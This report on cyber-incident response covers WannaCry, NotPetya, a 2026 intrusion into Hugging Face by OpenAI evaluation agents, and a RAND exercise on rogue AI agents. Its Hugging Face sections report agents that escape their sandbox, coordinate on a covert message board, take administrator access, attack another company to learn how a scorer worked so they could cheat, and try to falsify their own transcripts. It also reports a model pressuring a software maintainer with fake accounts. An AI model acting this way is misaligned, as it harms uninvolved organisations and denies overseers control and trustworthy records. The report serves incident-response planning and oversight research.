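On the day WannaCry struck, hospitals began reporting problems late in the morning. NHS England, which runs the health service's response to emergencies, first heard at 1.06 pm and declared a major incident at 4 pm. The Department of Health normally led on cyber matters, and NHS England was not chosen to lead the response until 6.45 pm. For most of the day it was therefore unclear who was in charge, and staff who needed help rang NHS England, the service's technology agency NHS Digital, or the police.

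That evening the researcher known as MalwareTech unknowingly activated an off switch in the worm by registering a domain name found in its code. Each new copy of the worm tried to contact that domain and carried on if there was no reply. MalwareTech had registered the name to watch the worm's traffic, and learned only afterwards that a reply made the worm stop. From then on, new infections no longer locked people out of their computers.

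Much of this was luck. The worm's creators did not have to include a switch and could have released another version without one. The timing was also lucky, because most family doctors' practices close at the weekend. The attack caused them little disruption at first, and staff had two days to prepare for Monday. By Sunday evening, 44 per cent of practices had installed the patch they needed. But skill also played a part. The person who registered the name had taken the worm apart on the day it appeared and knew, as the Conficker researchers had, that owning an address a worm contacts is a good way to study it.

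It is hard to say how much damage the switch prevented. The worm locked staff out of computers at 34 trusts (the organisations that run English hospitals and some other services), 29 of them in the north, the Midlands and the east. NHS England thinks this was because the worm reached those regions early in the day, before the switch worked. Over the following months, officials found 21 more trusts with computers that had tried to contact the address. Some had probably caught the worm too late for it to do damage, while others may only have been running security checks.

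Trusts caused some of the damage themselves by shutting down systems as a precaution. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Others had received no central advice in time and shut down their email and other systems on their own initiative. Each of those decisions was reasonable given what the trust knew, but once a trust had switched off its email, the national bodies could not email it the advice it lacked. NHS England and NHS Digital wrote to every trust on 14 May advising them not to pay the ransom, but the message did not always arrive. Staff turned to WhatsApp on their own phones, which worked well although it was not an official channel.

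WannaCry forced five trusts to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500, based on the usual number of follow-up visits. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer lost their appointments. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but nobody had counted the ambulances diverted to other hospitals or the appointments that family doctors cancelled.

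The Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack that assigned roles to national and local organisations, but it had never tested the plan locally. Even a short tabletop exercise could have raised the question of who would lead. If the facilitator had announced that email had stopped working, the exercise would probably also have exposed the other main problem, reliance on email.

Preparation might have mattered more than luck. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, and NHS Digital had sent out alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it, but had no power to make them. It had also inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Any trust could have kept the worm out by managing its firewall properly, even without the patch. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the audit office, who called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated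 attack" that basic good practice could have prevented.

### NotPetya at Maersk

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had broken into a Ukrainian software firm and hidden a backdoor for the worm in updates to its tax program, which about 80 per cent of businesses in Ukraine used. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had the program on a computer in Odessa.

*NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a Columbia University case study, describes a worm that disabled the networks of Ukrainian banks in seconds and crippled Maersk's offices across the world within minutes. Maersk's staff needed about two hours to disconnect the company's global network. That was not slow by ordinary standards, but the worm could spread wherever the network reached, so most of the harm came before anyone could have disconnected everything.

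Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) gives a calmer account. It says that staff began closing infected networks as soon as they knew of the attack, and shut down systems in the container businesses as a precaution. Six of the group's nine businesses carried on normally, and crews never lost control of a ship. But 17 of Maersk's 76 terminals stopped working. Cranes stood idle, lorries queued at the gates, and staff had to find temporary power for refrigerated containers before the food inside spoiled. For days afterwards, employees took bookings through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts and kept records on paper.

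The hardest part of Maersk's recovery from NotPetya was restoring its domain controllers, about 150 computers that keep track of the network and control who may use what. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but each domain controller was set up to restore itself from the others. This was a sensible precaution against losing one or two, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once, and NotPetya seemed to have destroyed every one. After calling hundreds of offices, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the worm arrived.

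The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data. An employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain, where as many as 600 people were rebuilding the network.

Accounts of how long Maersk took to recover from NotPetya differ, depending on the source and what it measures. Fortune (2017) reported that, the day after the attack, a Maersk executive said the company could resume operations "right away" once it had solved the problems. Maersk accepted bookings from existing customers again on 29 June and was operating more normally during the week of 3 July. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. *Delivering sustainable transformation*, from Deloitte, whose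 consultants helped with the work, gives the time as five weeks and the number of infected PCs as more than 60,000. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months.

Ten days was still remarkably fast for the core of the work. According to Supply Chain Dive, Snabe said that such a rebuild would normally take at least six months, and that the company's volume fell by only 20 per cent while it had almost no computers. An exercise planner could learn as much from the paper records and private email accounts as from the servers, because a company that has practised working without its computers can disconnect them sooner.

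Whether Maersk could have prevented the damage is disputed. The directors wrote that software updates were no effective protection against this kind of attack. That is partly true, because the worm could also spread to computers that had the latest patches. But the company's IT managers had warned about outdated systems and a network with too few internal barriers. Maersk had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out. Steinberg and colleagues point out that improving security did not count towards the managers' bonuses. Better barriers might have kept the worm from spreading beyond Ukraine, though they would not have protected the Odessa computer.

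### The bill, the culprit and the insurers

NotPetya's worldwide damage is usually put at $10 billion, a White House estimate that Steinberg and colleagues cite without a breakdown. They also list losses at individual companies: $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx, nearly $190 million at the snack producer Mondelēz, and up to $300 million at Maersk. These add up to less than $1.8 billion, so if the White House figure is right, more than four-fifths of the losses fell on others. Fei (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms* that NotPetya reached at least 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries. An average loss of about $4 million at each would make up the difference, so the White House figure is possible.

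The company figures are not very solid either, because each firm counted different things. Most of Maersk's estimate was revenue it expected to lose in July, whereas FedEx reported repair costs and related expenses. Some Maersk staff suspected that the company's figure was too low. It left out losses to people who depended on Maersk, such as American truckers. The head of one trade association put the truckers' unpaid costs in the tens of millions. On the other hand, some of Maersk's lost revenue probably went to competitors, so counting all of it overstates the total harm.

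Even at $10 billion, NotPetya cost only about a third as much as the cheapest of the loss-of-control scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced.

NotPetya looked at first like the work of criminals because it displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could have recovered the files, whether or not the victim paid. The attackers' intention therefore mattered to victims on the first day, because it determined whether negotiating was worthwhile. Establishing the attackers' identity took much longer. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, and American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in October 2020. By then Maersk had long since recovered. The group responsible is known as Sandworm. Nussbaum, in *When cyberwar struck its first civilian target*, calls NotPetya "probably the most expensive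 cyberattack in history".

The culprit's identity did matter to the insurers. According to Smarter MSP, a blog for IT companies, some refused to pay because they said NotPetya was an act of war. Merck's property insurance excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action", and its insurers argued that this covered a Russian military operation. A New Jersey court disagreed in December 2021, holding that the exclusion referred to armed conflict in the ordinary sense and that insurers who wanted it to cover cyberattacks should have changed the wording. An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024. Mondelēz had settled a similar case against its insurer in 2022.

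The rulings apply to the old policy wording. The Lloyd's of London insurance market has since told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, so a future victim's cover may depend on who was behind the attack. Responders therefore have a reason to preserve evidence even when it will not help them stop the attack. This is hard in a recovery like Maersk's, which involved reinstalling tens of thousands of computers as fast as possible.

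### Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

Fei makes the most direct comparison between these worms and AI in an opinion article from September 2026. He argues that slow investigations have been tolerable because defenders could usually contain the software in the meantime, as they did with WannaCry's off switch. They might not have that time with an AI-driven worm. It could continue after they had patched the flaw it first exploited, and seizing a server or arresting the person who released it might not stop it.

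His main evidence is the Toronto researchers' laboratory worm, which supports the claim that these containment methods could fail but doesn't show how often they would. Conficker is a useful check on the argument because it shows how fixed code helped defenders and how soon they could lose that advantage.

The Conficker group could register domain names in advance only because every copy of the worm followed the same rule for choosing them. WannaCry's kill switch worked because every copy made the same check. If an AI agent decides for itself where to look for instructions, responders can't list those places in advance. However, the ordinary program that connects an agent to its model is usually fixed, and analysts might find a predictable behavior or a mistake in it that all the copies share. Responders should look for one, but finding it would take luck, so their plan shouldn't depend on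 it.

Conficker also changed during the response. Its author watched the defenders and released a new version four days after they announced their group. But a person had to make each change and then get it to the infected computers. Agents that adapted by themselves would remove both delays, and defenders might then have too little time to organize. The Conficker group needed weeks to recruit the national registries, and it was preparing for a version whose start date it knew.

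The lesson of cutting off a central point of control applies to some agents but not others. Agents that rely on a commercial model are in one respect easier to stop than Conficker was, because a single provider can close the account, whereas the working group needed help from more than a hundred registries. But Conficker's history suggests that the attacker would then open other accounts or move to a model that nobody could switch off, much as Conficker's author moved to direct connections between infected computers. For agents that run on small open models, NotPetya is the closer precedent. It spread inside Maersk without waiting for instructions, and nobody found an address they could register to stop it everywhere, so staff had to disconnect their own network.

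The lesson about patching only partly applies to an adaptive worm. One patch was enough against WannaCry but not against NotPetya, which had other ways to spread, and Fei expects an adaptive worm to have even more. Patches would still leave it fewer routes, but an organisation could no longer assume it was safe because it had installed them.

The lessons from Maersk depend much less on how the attacking software makes its decisions. An agent may be better than a worm at getting through the barriers inside a network, but it cannot use a connection that does not exist. The Ghana controller survived because it had no power, and a deliberately disconnected backup would be just as safe from an AI agent if it was made before the agents got in. Maersk needed two hours to disconnect. If agents can move in minutes, that would be too slow, so an organisation has to decide beforehand what its staff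 may unplug without asking, and practise unplugging it.

The health service's difficulties on 12 May could all recur in an incident involving AI agents, because they had little to do with WannaCry's code. People did not know who was leading, precautionary shutdowns cut off the channels for advice, and the national agency could send warnings but not make anyone act on them. ICANN's outdated contact list was a similar problem. ICANN has since created a procedure that lets registries request a quick exemption from their contracts in an emergency, and in 2010 it was working on better contact details. Companies that run AI models or rent out computers could make the same preparations knowing only that they will have to reach one another in the next incident.

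Cleaning up may be the hardest part to plan for. The Conficker group had a free patch, a removal tool from Microsoft and a record of the infected addresses, but millions of computers stayed infected because no one could make their owners act. Agents that had copied themselves onto household devices would leave responders with the same problem, and responders might not have a removal tool that kept working. Piscitello doubted that volunteers of the same quality would always be available at short notice, and some national registries had told the group that they would stop blocking domain names. A response plan for such agents would need people whose job was to continue the work for years.

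## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion handled?

OpenAI staff noticed something wrong three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Each time, the work either continued or resumed within days.

The intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI models can attack flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on its own computers and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a more persistent research model that it never meant to release. Most of the public evidence about the response comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and outside reviewers have examined only part of it.

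### Warnings in May, June and July

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. The agents had made the board out of a shared server that supplied their software packages.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes a clearer warning on Saturday 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was checking which other services it could reach. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the server to post messages to each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

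The report gives no reasons for this advice. A hacking evaluation is bound to set off hacking alarms, so the responders may have thought they had dealt with the alert once they knew where it came from. They also seem to have missed the most serious fact, that the agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before.

The agents kept that access for more than a week. Late on 4 July they overloaded the server, and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an account that no employee had created, along with other signs that someone had taken control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 1.16 am on 6 July (all times here are in UTC), less than five and a half hours after the responders opened a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's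 maker the same day and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The repair was quick and competent, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though other responders had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed a compromised server without asking why agents that should have been isolated were working together. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and then had a new board by the afternoon of 8 July.

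OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the technical report, concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report says they "could have".

### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 9 July to 2.14 pm on 13 July. These figures come from its technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes. The worst of the intrusion began on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, when agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

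Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection partly to AI. The company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the system flagged the intrusion after connecting several of them. The notice is dated Thursday 16 July and places the detection "earlier this week", so the agents probably went undetected for much of the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

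OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. An exercise held on a Tuesday morning with every decision-maker in the room would not show how an organisation copes with a weekend alert.

To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that the agents had used, removed their access and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected and then began replacing others as a precaution. It also hired outside forensic specialists, informed the police and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. The agents' last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

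Hugging Face's success in shutting the agents out may not have been the only reason the attack stopped. Independent reviewers later found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons the reviewers could not establish. Hugging Face therefore faced fewer attackers by the time it finished shutting them out, and its success doesn't show how it would have fared against all of them.

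In its first notice, the company said that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. By 27 July it had found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related evaluation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the first notice expressed the right degree of certainty and that the company changed its account because the evidence had changed.

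### The models that refused to help

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The logs held more than 17,000 events, too many for people to read quickly, so the security team used AI to read them.

The team first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models over the internet. This required sending large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, this happened because the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the model that failed came from a leading American company, which Hugging Face did not name.

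The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team estimated that this let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The SANS Institute gives the same advice and warns against relying on a provider's promise to make exceptions. This is sensible for a company that, like Hugging Face, already owns the necessary computers. A commenter under Hugging Face's notice asked whether smaller organisations could manage with a much smaller model, which is still a fair question.

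Hugging Face did not argue that providers should remove their filters. A provider that dropped them for anyone who claimed to be under attack would also be helping attackers. OpenAI's answer was to admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models, but it did so only after the intrusion. A tabletop exercise could expose this problem cheaply if the facilitator asked the security team to submit a sample attack log to the AI model named in its playbook. (Strictly, that would be a test, because it checks a tool.)

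### How the two investigations met

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on a developer's own models, in a test for which the developer itself had reduced the safeguards. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and suggested that the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model with no safeguards.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data.

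Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. At 12.03 pm on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package server. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 5.37 pm. During those five and a half hours, the agents took control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a different internal model, in a separate run that day, found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Anyone cleaning up after one group of agents therefore has to assume that another group may find what they miss.

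At this point OpenAI still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own attacker had stolen them. The same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair.

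The two companies might have made the connection sooner. They were in touch on 17 July, and Hugging Face found evidence containing the name of one of OpenAI's servers, though OpenAI's report does not give the date it was found. If Hugging Face already had the evidence on the 17th, sharing a short list of suspicious server names and accounts could have revealed the connection within a day. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and neither company had a reason to treat the conversation as an exchange of evidence.

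OpenAI (2026) publicly confirmed its role on 21 July, the day after the match. In its statement, OpenAI said that its security team discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but the statement omits how much the link to Hugging Face depended on Hugging Face's answer. It also omits the 27 June alert and the 5 July outage. OpenAI described the outage at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Willison's timeline of that talk does not include the advice not to stop the run, which appears in the report three weeks later.

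### Switching the models off

The models kept running after the evaluation was stopped, since OpenAI was also using them in other research. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut most of the research environment's outgoing connections.

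OpenAI took longer to shut down the models themselves. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and had locked the models' weights (their parameters). On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 28 July, it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The next day, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been little used and which staff had identified only after the 23 July shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol remained on sale with its normal safeguards.

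The dates in the two companies' accounts give these delays:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and advice not to stop, 27 June | Agents' first command on a Hugging Face machine, 11 July | 14 days |
| Rebuilt server online, 6 July | Agents back on the internet, 8 July | 47 hours |
| First command on a Hugging Face machine, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | nearly 8 days |
| Last recorded action at Hugging Face, 13 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 3 days |
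| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | Matching of credentials, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | 5½ hours |
| Matching of credentials, 20 July | Public confirmation, 21 July | 1 day |
| Matching of credentials, 20 July | All use of the research model stopped, 25 July | 5 days |
| Matching of credentials, 20 July | Last related version shut down, 29 July | 9 days |

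Nothing OpenAI did from 19 July on could have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion there had ended six days earlier. A faster shutdown would have reduced the damage to OpenAI's own network. To prevent the intrusion, somebody would have had to decide differently on 27 June, or keep the evaluations closed after 5 July until OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing.

The nine days at the end of the table also suggest that a company can fully carry out an order to shut down a model only if it has a complete list of where the model's versions are running.

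### Did a model get out?

Neither company reports that any model was copied outside OpenAI. By their accounts, the agents acted on other organisations' systems while the models that guided them kept running at OpenAI. The agents placed small control programs on Hugging Face's machines, which fetched and carried out instructions but did not contain the models. They also used outside accounts and another company's customer workload as bases. Hugging Face's first notice mentions "self-migrating command-and-control", which refers to the channel that carried the instructions, not to a model copying itself.

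OpenAI does not state outright in its technical report that no weights left the company. Its account of the shutdown is consistent with none having left, since it describes locking up copies on its own systems and mentions no search for copies elsewhere. But as Dubach points out about findings of this kind, a lack of bulk copying in the logs that investigators reviewed doesn't prove that nothing left. A direct statement from OpenAI would have been useful, because whether switching off the models at OpenAI was enough depends on whether any weights had left.

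### What the independent reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

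In their review, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of setting up the board. The error is understandable, since Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents took and did, while the reviewers could read what the agents wrote during the attack.

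The reviewers found that agents had tried to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated were misleading in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a team investigating agents should compare their transcripts with logs that the agents cannot reach.

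METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers say that, except where they note it, any removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They also say that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. The data lacked a small part of the activity under review, and the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

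The review's biggest limitation is that it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but it worked for OpenAI's lawyers. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did but must rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

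### OpenAI's new rules

The report of 26 August promises to add a procedure for misbehaving models to OpenAI's existing plan for AI safety incidents. It has four parts:

- Severity triggers will specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and what response each level requires. The examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- An escalation procedure will cover warnings from employees as well as from automatic monitors.
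- The plan will name the teams that must take part, including security and safety staff.
- Decision rights will settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart.

OpenAI has also added automatic alerts to its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the alert.

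The 30-minute rule is the most important of these changes because it requires a severe alert to stop the run unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule still might not have changed that day's decision. The responders knew that the alert was genuine, but they also knew that it came from an authorised evaluation, and a tired engineer could easily call that a false positive. The result would depend largely on how the severity triggers classify such a case, and OpenAI was still developing them in August.

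OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques on this kind of behaviour after the incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would detect the next one. An earlier page would also help only if the person who received it stopped the run, and OpenAI already had a warning two weeks ahead.

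### What critics found missing

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The report also contains no code snippets and quotes only one of the agents' messages, a request for a missing file, whereas Hugging Face had published commands and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's blog post of the same day partly fills this gap by quoting several more messages.

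*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially no reasoning by the company's employees. Readers learn that on-call staff advised against stopping the run, but not what they knew, whether they had the authority to stop it, whom they told, or why the news had not reached the leaders by 5 July. An after-action report would normally begin with those questions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its early response, so it may answer some of these questions later. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether clearer rules about who could stop the run would have fixed the problem, because the staff may have had that authority and chosen not to use it.

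In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, disagrees with the emphasis on the agents' abilities. He sees an ordinary operational failure: OpenAI put agents trained to find flaws into an environment where they all shared a component with network access, and did not plan for a breakout. The June and July warnings support him, because conventional monitoring tools raised both alerts and conventional caution would have been enough to act on them. His argument works less well for what happened after 5 July, when OpenAI repaired its server and the agents got around the repair in two days. A human attacker could have done the same, but few organisations expect to face hundreds of attackers sharing notes.

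Schneier, a security technologist, asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved the worm's author acted with intent, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Hugging Face had informed the police before anyone knew that the attacker was OpenAI, and the two companies soon began working together.

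METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and analyse the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, such as doing things their users did not want, escaping from tests and fabricating results.

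### Other incidents in 2026

Several other organisations disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which staff had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a similar intrusion (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered companies' systems (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies*, 2026). In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When its researchers replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's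 incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Responders who discover that a test has reached real systems should therefore cut the connection first, because correcting the agent's instructions may not stop it.

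## What did officials decide in simulated AI emergencies?

Company staff made nearly all the publicly known decisions during the Hugging Face intrusion. If agents were spreading through water and power systems in several countries, ministers and their advisers would have to make some of the decisions. Most of the evidence of how they might decide comes from exercises. The closest published match to such an incident is Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025.

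### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with different kinds of people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an emergency that unfolds in two turns.

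When the committee first meets, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the members, who ask questions and then discuss what the president should do.

In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own, have since spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

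RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the committee's recommendations in the first turn do not affect the news in the second. RAND often calls these sessions games, but they are tabletop exercises as this report uses the term. They cannot show whether any of the recommendations would have worked.

According to the report's table, the 50 participants were 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 current or former government officials. The fourth group had 11 officials and no analysts, while the third had 11 analysts and one official. This uneven split is useful because anything that came up in all four runs came up both among officials and in a group that was almost all analysts.

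Government participants came from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not list the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the cybersecurity agency CISA. RAND looked for outside participants in universities and think tanks, and the report mentions none from AI developers or from power and water companies. The people who would have to carry out many of the committee's recommendations therefore seem to have been absent.

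### Who did it?

The committee's recommendations depended mainly on whom its members blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

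Participants saw mobilising against China and asking for its help as mutually exclusive, because a government cannot easily do both at once. People in all four groups suggested that the United States invest in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks.

Smith and colleagues published their account in October 2025. Nine months later, AI agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident that fitted none of those three descriptions well. The agents belonged to an American company that was running an authorised test and did not know what they had done. A committee that had guessed "China" and acted on it would have confronted the wrong country. The case suggests that participants were right to ask for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

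The scenario also made the committee's task easier by confirming the culprit after one week. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence seven days after the agents' last recorded action, but the British and American governments took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. A real committee might have to make most of its decisions before it knew who was responsible.

Participants looked for "no-regret" responses, meaning steps they could take regardless of who was to blame. They named three: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A committee could order the data centres isolated and expect it done that day, but the other two steps are mostly preparation and are better done before the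 attack.

"No-regret" here means only that the choice does not depend on the culprit. Isolating a data centre could still cut off every customer whose services run there, including those the attackers never touched. Participants knew their emergency measures would have large economic and social effects, and asked for estimates before choosing.

All four groups also worried about further attacks. Participants said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them to respond more aggressively and to take preventive action that was itself disruptive. This is troubling because responders know least at the start of an incident, when an aggressive mistake would be hardest to recognise.

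### What to switch off

In every run, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and isolate critical infrastructure from attack. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could organise a shutdown on that scale. Lacking anything more precise, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers sectors such as water supply but does not specify which pumping stations to disconnect first.

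Participants would have preferred to shut down only the riskiest systems. To do that, the government would have to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use, and reach the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Some participants suggested building hardware shutdown switches into the machines, because an attacker who controlled the software could disable a software switch. When two groups considered how the country might have introduced such switches beforehand, members raised concerns about security and civil rights.

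During WannaCry, some hospital trusts that reported no infection disrupted their own work by shutting down systems as a precaution, which supports the participants' wish for precision.

It is less clear that shutting down equipment on this scale was the right thing to discuss. Smith and colleagues specify that the agents had spread across the world's systems, but not where the agents' models were running or whether any company could have stopped them there. Participants therefore had no provider to call, so they thought about disconnecting machines. In the scenario summary, the government is also already considering a shutdown of digital systems in the first turn, and participants discussed courses of action that the organisers had prepared. Their interest in shutdowns is therefore weak evidence that shutdowns are the best response. Their inability to say what they would shut down is more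 informative, because the organisers did not write it into the scenario.

### Agents that do not answer

Once they knew that agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, presumably including much of the equipment that hospitals and repair crews were relying on.

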